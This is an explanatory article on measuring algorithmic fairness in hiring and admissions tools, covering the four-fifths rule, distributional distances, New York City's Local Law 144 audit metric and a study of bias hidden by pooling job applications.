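# Group averages, similar individuals and whole distributions: three ways to measure algorithmic fairness

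## Three ways to measure whether an algorithm is fair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat people justly when they help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a university place or bail. In many of these systems, a program computes a score, say from 0 to 100, from what an organisation knows about an applicant. The organisation then selects everyone whose score is above a threshold. Sometimes a high score counts against the person, as when a court's software flags defendants who may reoffend, but the arithmetic is the same. Most complaints about these systems concern whether they put one group at a disadvantage compared with another, such as men and women or black and white applicants.

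An auditor can measure fairness by comparing one average per group, such as the share of men and the share of women who are accepted. The auditor can instead ignore groups and check whether people who are alike in the ways that matter for the task get similar results. A third way is to compare the full distribution of results in each group. The same system can pass one of these checks and badly fail another, as an example with a few invented applicants can show.

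### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women get an interview, the rates are 50% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.6.

US employment regulators have compared that ratio with a rule of thumb since 1978. Under the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2009) describes adverse impact as a "substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages members of a race, sex or ethnic group. An impact ratio of 0.6 is well below 0.8, but an employer can still defend the procedure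 by validating it, which means showing with evidence that it measures something the job requires.

The threshold is also flexible in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies ordinarily take no action over its separate parts. Screening software that rejects too many women can therefore go unchallenged if a later interview stage offsets the imbalance.

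The federal government is now withdrawing the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. A month later National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission planned to rescind their interpretive part, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes hiring rules for federal agencies, removed its own references to the guidelines effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows private plaintiffs and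 state agencies to challenge practices that have unequal effects, whatever happens to the rule of thumb.

The four-fifths threshold never had any special standing outside American employment law. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies an open-source toolkit for measuring bias in models, criticises declaring any model fair once its ratio exceeds 80%. Developers who do this confuse fairness with legal safety, and they may not be legally safe either, because a court would look at the particulars of the case.

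### Demographic parity and its gap

Demographic parity is the condition that outcomes are statistically independent of group membership. If it holds, learning that an applicant is a woman tells you nothing about the result she is likely to get. For a single yes/no decision this comes down to equal selection rates. For scores it demands a good deal more. As Fairlearn sets it out, the same share of every group $a$ must score at or above $z$, whatever value of $z$ one picks:

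$$P(\text{score} \ge z \mid \text{group } a) = P(\text{score} \ge z) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } z.$$

Real systems seldom meet this exactly, so auditors measure how far off they are, usually with the demographic parity gap. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of this gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates at the threshold in use and the difference between their mean scores. Both are group-mean metrics, fairness measures that compare one average per group (a selection rate is an average of ones and zeros). Comparisons of error rates, such as the share of each group that a program wrongly flags as dangerous, are also group-mean metrics.

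The mean-score form is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a mean gap of zero does not establish demographic parity for scores. For example, if four male applicants score 48, 49, 51 and 52, and four female applicants score 20, 30, 70 and 80, both groups have a mean of 50. An auditor who compares only the means would find no gap, even though the women's scores are much more spread out.

Now let the organisation select everyone above 60. No man passes, and half the women do. The gap in selection rates is 50 percentage points and the men's impact ratio is 0. With other thresholds the same eight scores give quite different answers:

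| Threshold | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in rates | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 0.75 |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 0.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 0 |
| 75 | 0% | 25% | 25 points | 0 |

At 40 the women are worse off, at 60 the men are, and at 50 the system looks perfect. Kim and colleagues give this dependence on the threshold as the limitation of the rate gap, and as the reason why researchers turned to comparing whole distributions. (Eight people are too few for any regulator, of course. If two passes fell at random among four men and four women, both would go to women 6 times in 28. The example is about arithmetic, and the same pattern with 8,000 applicants would be no accident.)

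### Comparing two people

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote as an inequality that must hold for every pair of people $x$ and $y$:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y).$$

$M$ is the system, and $Mx$ is the set of probabilities with which it gives person $x$ each possible outcome. The similarity metric $d$, on the right, sets how far apart two people are for a given task. $D$, on the left, is a distance between two sets of probabilities. If the metric puts two job applicants 0.1 apart, then with the simplest choice of $D$, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The formula doesn't mention groups, and it can't be applied until someone specifies $d$.

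### Two distances between distributions

The simplest choice of $D$ is total variation distance, and it can compare two groups as easily as two people. Distributional fairness requires that the whole distribution of outcomes, and not only its average, be close across groups, so an auditor who wants to test for it needs a number for "close". If $P(a)$ is the share of one group that gets outcome $a$, and $Q(a)$ the share of the other group, then

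$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Among the eight applicants, each score belongs to a quarter of one group and to nobody in the other. The absolute differences therefore add up to eight quarters, or 2, and half of that is 1, the maximum, even though the groups have equal means.

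Earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, takes account of how far apart the scores lie. Picture each group's distribution as a pile of earth along the score line. The distance is the least average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{a,b} \pi(a, b)\,|a - b|.$$

The plan $\pi$ lists how much of the first pile at score $a$ goes to score $b$ in the second. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) describes it as a table whose rows must add up to one group's distribution and whose columns must add up to the other's. The minimum is taken over all such tables. For two groups of equal size on a single scale, pairing the lowest score with the lowest, and so on upwards, gives the smallest total movement. Pairing 48 with 20 and 52 with 80 moves scores by 28 + 28 = 56 points, whereas pairing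 48 with 80 and 52 with 20 moves them by 32 + 32 = 64.

For the eight applicants, the 48 moves to 20, a distance of 28 points. The 49 moves to 30 and the 51 moves to 70, a distance of 19 points each. The 52 moves to 80, a distance of 28 points. The total is 94, and dividing by four people gives an earth mover's distance of 23.5 points.

The same figure can be found by comparing selection rates at every threshold. The men's rate is higher by 0.25 for thresholds from 20 to 30, by 0.5 from 30 to 48, and by 0.25 from 48 to 49. Multiplying each gap by the width of its range gives a total area of 2.5 + 9 + 0.25 = 11.75. Between 49 and 51 the rates are equal. Above 51 the same gaps appear in reverse order and favour the women, which gives another area of 11.75. The earth mover's distance is the sum of the two areas, 23.5, while the gap between the means is their difference, 0. Because the mean-score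 gap is a net figure, a disadvantage to women at low thresholds can cancel a disadvantage to men at high ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, a distance of 23.5 also means that a threshold picked at random would produce an expected gap in selection rates of 23.5 percentage points.

The two distances can differ sharply. If one group has the men's scores and the other has the same scores plus half a point (48.5, 49.5, 51.5 and 52.5), no score occurs in both groups, so total variation is still 1. Earth mover's distance is 0.5, because every score has to move half a point. Total variation depends only on whether outcomes match exactly, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

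This is a serious defect for finely graded scores. If an auditor splits one large group in two at random and records scores to six decimal places, hardly anyone in one half will share a score with anyone in the other, so total variation will be close to 1 even though the halves differ only by chance. Sorting scores into bands first avoids this, but the result then depends on the bands. With bands ten points wide (40 up to 50, 50 up to 60), total variation drops from 1 to 0 for the half-point pair but stays at 1 for the eight applicants. With only two bands, split at 50, it drops to 0 for the eight applicants as well.

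Earth mover's distance can be small even when the gap in selection rates is large, so it isn't simply better than total variation. Suppose every man scores 59.8 and every woman 60.3. The earth mover's distance is again 0.5, which looks negligible, but a threshold of 60 rejects all the men and accepts all the women. The gap in selection rates never exceeds the total variation distance, whatever the threshold, while earth mover's distance gives no such guarantee. Kim and colleagues also list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which sits between these two. On scores, it is the largest gap in selection rates that any threshold could produce. For the eight applicants, it is 0.5.

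Earth mover's distance also depends on the units of the scores, while total variation does not. A distance of 23.5 points on a 100-point scale becomes 0.235 if the developer divides every score by 100, and either number is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

### When the extra work adds nothing

All of this assumes that there is a spread of outcomes to compare. A single yes/no decision has none to speak of. If a share $p$ of the men and a share $q$ of the women get a yes, then the remaining $1-p$ and $1-q$ get a no, and there is nothing more to know about either distribution. Put these shares into the formula for total variation:

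$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p - q| + |(1-p) - (1-q)|\big) = |p - q|.$$

Earth mover's distance gives the same result if no counts as 0 and yes as 1, since a share $|p-q|$ of the earth must move a distance of 1. At the threshold of 60, with no men and half the women selected, the gap in rates, the total variation distance and the earth mover's distance are all 0.5. A vendor who advertises a distributional test of hire/reject decisions is therefore selling a measure of the gap in selection rates.

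Distributional tests add information when the system hands out scores, when the threshold may change, or when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a college offers places to 30% of applicants from each of two groups. In one group it puts another 40% on a waiting list and refuses 30%, while in the other it refuses the remaining 70%. The offer rates are equal, but the total variation distance between the two groups' outcomes is ½ × (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. To use earth mover's distance, the auditor would first have to decide how far a waiting list is from an offer and from a refusal. Such distances are hard to choose when the outcomes have no natural order, such as which of several advertisements a person sees.

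The choice of what to record as the outcome can matter as much as the choice of distance. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues imagine a Blue College that draws applicants from a private School A and a public School B. Every applicant from School A has a 25% chance of admission, whatever their grades. At School B, the top quarter by grades are certain to get in and everyone else is certain to be refused. Both schools have a selection rate of 25%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the auditor records each applicant's probability of admission instead of the final decision, the distributions are far apart, with everyone from School A at 0.25, a quarter of School B's applicants at 1 and the rest at 0. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a quarter of the earth by 0.75 and the rest by 0.25, which gives an earth mover's distance of 0.375. Their own simulation used a variant that squares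 the distances, and it also detected a difference that the impact ratio missed.

They conclude that the policy is unfair to the bottom three quarters at School B. The distance alone does not seem to support that conclusion, because it is the same in both directions. One could equally argue that the policy is unfair to the best students at School A, who face a lottery while their counterparts at School B are guaranteed admission. The test also requires the admission probabilities, which an outsider who sees only a list of admissions does not have.

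### Equal distributions, unequal treatment

An algorithm can be unfair to individuals even when the distance between two groups' full score distributions is zero. For example, four men and four women might receive the same set of scores, 80, 70, 30 and 20. Among the men, scores rise with qualifications, so the best qualified gets 80 and the least qualified 20. Among the women, the order is reversed, so the best qualified gets 20 and the least qualified 80. The means are equal, total variation and earth mover's distance are both 0, and the selection rates are equal at every threshold, so demographic parity holds in its strictest form. But with a threshold of 60, the organisation selects the two best qualified men and the two least qualified women.

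Carelessness can produce a milder version of such a system, even if nobody intends it. Fairlearn quotes an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees then perform worse on average, and their group gets a poor track record through no fault of its better candidates.

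Individual fairness does detect the reversed list. A man and a woman with equal qualifications are at distance 0, so the inequality requires that they have the same chance of passing. But at a threshold of 60, the best man is certain to pass and the best woman is certain to fail. The check works only if the similarity metric uses evidence of merit that is independent of the scores, so an auditor who has only scores and group labels cannot run it.

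## New York City's hiring audits: from average scores to the median

New York City requires employers to publish bias audits that need little more than scores and group labels. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bans the use of automated tools to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The council let the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) decide what auditors should calculate. For tools that sort people into yes and no, the department could use the impact ratio from federal practice. But many tools only produce a score, and without a threshold there is no selection rate from which to calculate the ratio.

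### Why the department dropped the average

DCWP first proposed comparing average scores. Its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (September 2022) defined a scoring tool's impact ratio as a group's average score divided by the average score of the highest-scoring group. In the notice's invented example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". White men average 86 and Hispanic women 47, so the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 47 ÷ 86, or 0.547.

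This ratio depends on where the scale starts, a defect unrelated to the spread of scores. If the vendor added 200 points to everybody's score, the candidates' ranking would stay the same, but the ratio would rise to 247 ÷ 286, or 0.86, and clear the four-fifths mark. Scales that start well above zero are not unusual. American credit scores, for example, typically start at 300.

So many people wanted to take part in the public hearing that the department moved it from 24 October to 4 November, according to the blog Law and the Workplace. The written comments are on the city's rules website, under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*. In one of them, Holistic AI, a London company that sells audit software, objected that a mean "will not be informative" if the scores include outliers or form two separate clusters, and recommended looking at the distribution.

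In December the second version of DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The median has half the scores on either side. The department said its revisions responded to "various issues raised in the comments" but did not explain this one in the notices. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* attributes the change to concerns raised at the hearing about the suitability of averages. That is probably right, given the timing and the company's own objection.

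The replacement metric also drew criticism. In a comment filed under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* in January 2023, Holistic AI warned that two-cluster distributions could make the new metric misleading too. Fred Oswald, a Rice University psychologist who has developed and evaluated selection tests for over two decades, called the scoring rate "unorthodox" and at best an indirect guide to how a tool performs. He objected that it ignores the groups' score distributions and may not reflect the effect of actual selection. DCWP still kept the metric in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* of April 2023, and the rule took effect on 5 July.

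The switch to the median fixed the problems with outliers and with the starting point of the scale, because a median depends only on the order of the candidates. But the city was still using a group-mean metric.

### The calculation, step by step

For a tool that gives scores, the final rule sets out a minimum:

1. Find the median score $m$ of the full sample of applicants.
2. For each category of people, work out the scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above $m$.
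3. Divide each scoring rate by that of the highest-scoring category. The result is the impact ratio.
4. Do this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.
5. Report how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

In symbols, the impact ratio of group $g$ is

$$\text{IR}_g = \frac{P(\text{score} > m \mid g)}{\max_h P(\text{score} > m \mid h)}.$$

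In the earlier example of eight applicants, the men scored 48, 49, 51 and 52 and the women scored 20, 30, 70 and 80. The median is 50. Two men and two women score above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and both impact ratios are 1. The discarded rule would also have given ratios of 1, because both groups average 50. But the top two applicants are both women, so an employer who interviewed only the two highest scorers would see no men.

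The department's worked example shows why it required combined categories. In a sample of 168 applicants, 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82, and an audit by sex alone would find nothing below four-fifths. But only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33.

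Small groups also make the ratios in this table unstable. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth man had swapped places with a white man just above the median, his category's rate would be 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would drop from 1 to 0.75. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the 168 people. Oswald had asked why audits don't report this kind of uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals, and the final rule still doesn't require them to.

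Ties can make the impact ratio undefined. If a tool awards one to five stars and 60% of applicants get five, the median is five. Nobody scores above the median, so every group's scoring rate is zero and the impact ratio is 0 ÷ 0.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 complies as fully as one that publishes 1.

### Every cut-off instead of one

A month after the second hearing, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. All of them worked for Holistic AI, which sells compliance with the law and so has an interest in more elaborate audits. Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144* advertises a platform that calculates the required ratios and flags disparities. This conflict of interest matters mainly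 for the paper's real data, which came from an unnamed recruitment company, since anyone can redo the arithmetic in the theoretical examples.

Their starting point is a curve. Reject the lowest-scoring share $p$ of all candidates, compute each group's impact ratio $r_g(p)$ among the rest, and repeat for every $p$ from 0 to 1. The city's metric is the single point at $p = 0.5$. They propose two summaries of the whole curve:

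$$\text{AucDI}_g = \int_0^1 r_g(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{PfDI}_g = \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}[r_g(p) \ge 0.8]\,dp.$$

AucDI is the average impact ratio over all cut-offs, and PfDI is the proportion of cut-offs at which the group passes the four-fifths rule. Both equal 1 if the groups have identical score distributions. Filippi and colleagues tentatively treat values under 0.8 as a warning. An auditor who knows roughly how selective the employer is can give more weight to the cut-offs the employer is likely to use.

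With eight applicants there are only eight cut-offs to consider:

| Candidates selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Men's impact ratio | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 100% | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

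The city's audit uses only the fourth row. Averaging the last two columns gives an AucDI of 0.69 for men and 0.86 for women, so AucDI flags bias only against men. PfDI is 5/8, or 0.625, for both groups, so it flags bias against both.

The lopsided AucDI is a little odd, because the two sets of scores mirror each other around 50. When the employer selects two people, the men's rate is 50 points lower than the women's and the ratio is 0. When it selects six, the women's rate is 50 points lower than the men's, but the ratio is 0.5. Oswald described this quirk in an earlier comment to DCWP, in September 2022. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the four-fifths rule, while rates of 76% and 95% do not, although the first gap is half a point and the second is 19 points. AucDI has the same quirk because it averages the ratio over all cut-offs.

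Filippi and colleagues' theoretical examples are smoother versions of the same situation. In one, both groups have bell-shaped distributions centred on 50, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) shrinks in one group as it grows in the other. The city's old and new metrics both stay at 1. Yet when the standard deviations reach 2 and 18, a threshold of 60 excludes practically everyone in the narrow group and admits 29% of the wide one. In another example, one group's scores are close to 50 and the other's cluster around 20 and 80, and both metrics are again 1.

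The remaining example is closer to what one might fear in hiring. In both groups, the weaker half clusters around 30. The stronger half clusters around 70 in the first group and 80 in the second, so all the disadvantage falls on the first group's best candidates. The averages are 50 and 55, a ratio of 0.91, and the median ratio is close to 1. If the upper clusters are tight, a threshold of 75 selects half of the second group and nobody from the first.

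Both measures can also miss a disparity when scores follow an ordinary bell curve. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 10, one centred on 50 and the other on 48. The ratio of averages is 0.96 and the median ratio is 0.85, so both look fine. But an employer that takes only people who score above 65, about one candidate in 18, has an impact ratio of 0.67. Small shifts in a bell curve matter most in the tail, and employers often hire from the tail rather than from the whole top half, which is what the median ratio measures. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a single year, or about 29 for each.

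### A test on 77,460 candidates

The recruitment company gave Filippi and colleagues scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, with their gender and ethnicity. It passed everyone above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, which allowed a direct comparison between the median metric and the ratio at the real threshold. Ten models and two attributes make 20 comparisons. In 16 of them the two ratios agreed about which groups fell below 0.8. The four disagreements all concerned ethnicity:

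| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Median ratio | Ratio at real threshold | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 3, two or more races | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Predictor 5, two or more races | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

Filippi and colleagues count three cases in which the median masked bias. The case for Predictor 1 is very weak, since 0.800 and 0.786 are nearly equal. The other two are solid, and both involve candidates of two or more races. For Predictor 2, the median showed bias that did not appear at the real threshold.

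The proposed alternatives do not perform especially well in this table. AucDI is above 0.8 in both solid cases, so it misses them, as the median did. PfDI catches them, but it also flags the Asian candidates of Predictor 2, who did well at the threshold the company used. Filippi and colleagues agree that audits should use the real threshold whenever there is one. They recommend whole-curve measures for tools whose threshold is unknown or doesn't exist, and they advise computing several metrics in any case. Researchers have since used income data to study how much a trained model's apparent fairness can change with the threshold.

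The ratio of average scores clearly performed worst. For Black candidates under Predictor 3, it was 0.84, while the ratio at the real threshold was 0.70 and the median ratio was 0.72. In the four sets of results where the measures disagreed, the ratio of averages was never below 0.8 for any group. Dropping it was an improvement, even though the department's replacement, the median, can also miss disparities.

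### The case for one published ratio

A simple ratio has advantages for a law that thousands of employers must follow. The auditor doesn't need the model's code or evidence of who was the better candidate, and a vendor with hundreds of clients doesn't need to know each client's cutoff score. The payroll company ADP commented on the first draft of the rules, which still used the average. Its letter, which appears in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called the minimum requirements "clear and achievable" and noted that they left room for more sophisticated analyses.

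Outsiders can also check the result. BABL AI, an auditing firm, asked the department to show the number of applicants beside each scoring rate, because readers need it to judge how reliable a ratio is. The final rule requires that number. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted "a statement on adverse impact" to replace the published rates and ratios, which would have left readers to rely on the employer's word.

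A fixed formula also limits discretion. AucDI requires someone to choose how to weight the cut-offs, and if a vendor chooses, it will tend to prefer weights that suit it. But Jiahao Chen, an auditing consultant, argued to DCWP that the rules should not fix any one metric or threshold, and should require tests of statistical validity. Both concerns seem fair, and the city could address much of each by requiring the same simple ratio at several cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of candidates, which anyone could still recompute. The New York Civil Liberties Union made a related request, that employers publish any difference between the cut-off in the audit and the one they use in practice.

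### Missing people, test data and mismatched tools

The audits also lack data, which a better formula would not fix. Vendors told the department that they often have no information on candidates' race or sex. Some avoid collecting it for privacy reasons, and many applicants decline to give it. Chen pointed out that people do not decline at random. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but the rule sets no limit on that number.

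A single applicant who doesn't state their sex can change the impact ratio. Suppose the woman who scored 20 leaves that question blank. If the auditor still counts her score towards the median, the median stays at 50, two of the three remaining women are above it, and the men's impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.75. If the auditor drops her score, the median of the other seven is 51, only one of the four men is above it, and the men's ratio is 0.375. The rule supports either reading, because it calls for the median of "the full sample of applicants" but also excludes people of unknown category from the required calculations.

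An employer may also rely on test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule defines test data as any audit data that does not come from real use of the tool, and the summary must explain where it came from. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, had asked the city how much data is enough and whether simulated candidates could be used. The final rule gives examples but sets no minimum sample size. An audit of simulated candidates can show how a tool treats those candidates, but they may differ a good deal from the people who apply.

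Auditors can also measure the wrong stage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, notes that the rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or all or part of the hiring process. The rules also let auditors exclude historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the summary discloses it. If the auditor counts final selections, a manager who favours diversity can offset the tool's bias. If the auditor uses median scores, the result may have little relevance to an employer that reads only the first page of a ranked list. Audits may also combine data from many employers and jobs, which can hide bias in any one of them.

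Published audits have confirmed that such gaps matter in practice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits made under the law, which they had collected while building compliance software for their firm, Eticas.ai. The difficulties they discuss include data requirements, data reliability, demographic inclusiveness and the impact ratios themselves.

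Many tools may never be audited, because the law applies only to those that "substantially assist" a decision. The department took this to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, weights it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2022), showed how easily an employer could avoid the law under this definition. Two tools with equal weight would both be exempt, and so might a tool that counts for 40% of a decision, while one that counts for 15% could be covered if every other factor counted for less. BABL AI commented that, in its experience, employers very rarely use tools in any of the three ways, but the department kept the definition.

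### Enforcement and the federal retreat

The department has not enforced the law strictly. The New York State Comptroller's Office audited its enforcement and found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive checking and inadequate reviews of bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. In response, a January 2026 briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, warned clients of greater risk. The briefing describes the same duties as before, with the same selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios, so stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still use the median.

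Federal policy has moved the other way. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employment practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidance on the four-fifths rule is part of the same effort.

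None of this repeals Local Law 144. DCWP described its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, but it wrote the formulas into its own rule, so they would still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn. The city also seems less exposed than a state that punishes unequal results, because Local Law 144 requires employers to audit and disclose whatever the ratio is. The main effect is on how readers interpret the published ratios. The city's rule sets no pass mark, so readers have judged the ratios against the federal figure of four-fifths, which is losing its official backing. New York's audits also take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger employers file with the EEOC, so a change to that form could alter which groups the city's auditors compare.

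## Four million job applications: bias hidden by pooling

A company that screens applicants for many employers can pass a bias audit on its combined data even if it rejects one racial group far more often for some of the jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in records from pymetrics, an American vendor that tests applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied them under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but gave it no veto over the findings.

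Applicants play 12 or 16 games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, which becomes "recommend" if it is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. They had no data on employers' final decisions, but a position draws 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter is unlikely to review applicants who were not recommended. Some clients use finer categories, such as "highly recommend". A client that interviews only people in that category applies a stricter threshold, which the study did not test.

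### Passing overall, failing job by job

Pooling all the applications gives a selection rate of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Every group's ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold. But under US guidelines, the test applies to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues applied it that way, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions.

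| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62% represents 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of applicants rather than applications.

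If Black applicants to these positions had passed at the same rate as each position's most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

Dilution probably explains much of why gaps of that size disappear from the total, because three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that did not show adverse impact. Some of the losses also seem to be offset elsewhere, since those 11,513 extra recommendations would lift the pooled Black selection rate to about 60%, above the white rate. Black applicants may therefore have small advantages in many other positions, or may apply more often to jobs with high pass rates. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, to imagine a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks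 balanced. She said this was roughly what they found. But if large losses in some jobs were offset by equally large gains in others, white applicants should fail the four-fifths test in many positions, and they fail it in only 4 of 877.

Pooling can also create a gap that is absent from the separate decisions. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. They found no general bias against women within individual departments, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

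### Separating bias from bad luck

A selection rate based on a few dozen people can be low by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues required a position to fail two tests. The impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be statistically significant, which they checked with

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{q(1-q)}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n_g}.$$

Here $s_g$ is the selection rate of the group in question, $s_{\text{top}}$ is the rate of the most selected group, $n_g$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are their numbers of applicants, and $q$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator $\sigma$ is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A gap is treated as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. Suppose 12 of 30 Black applicants and 36 of 60 white applicants pass. The impact ratio is 0.67, but $z$ is only 1.79, so the position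 does not count. If 40 of 100 and 120 of 200 pass, the ratio is the same but $z$ rises to 3.27.

Running the test hundreds of times also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, then 772 tests of unbiased positions would produce about 39. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and sets stricter limits for smaller p-values. The limit is 0.05 ÷ 772 for the smallest p-value, 100 × 0.05 ÷ 772 for the hundredth smallest, and so on. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

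Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would show adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this higher figure may matter just as much in practice, because the EEOC may choose to investigate only employers that have such positions. Both counts use whichever group did best in a position as the comparison group, and choosing that group after seeing the results makes a significant gap somewhat easier to find.

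### Where the figure of 0.839 comes from

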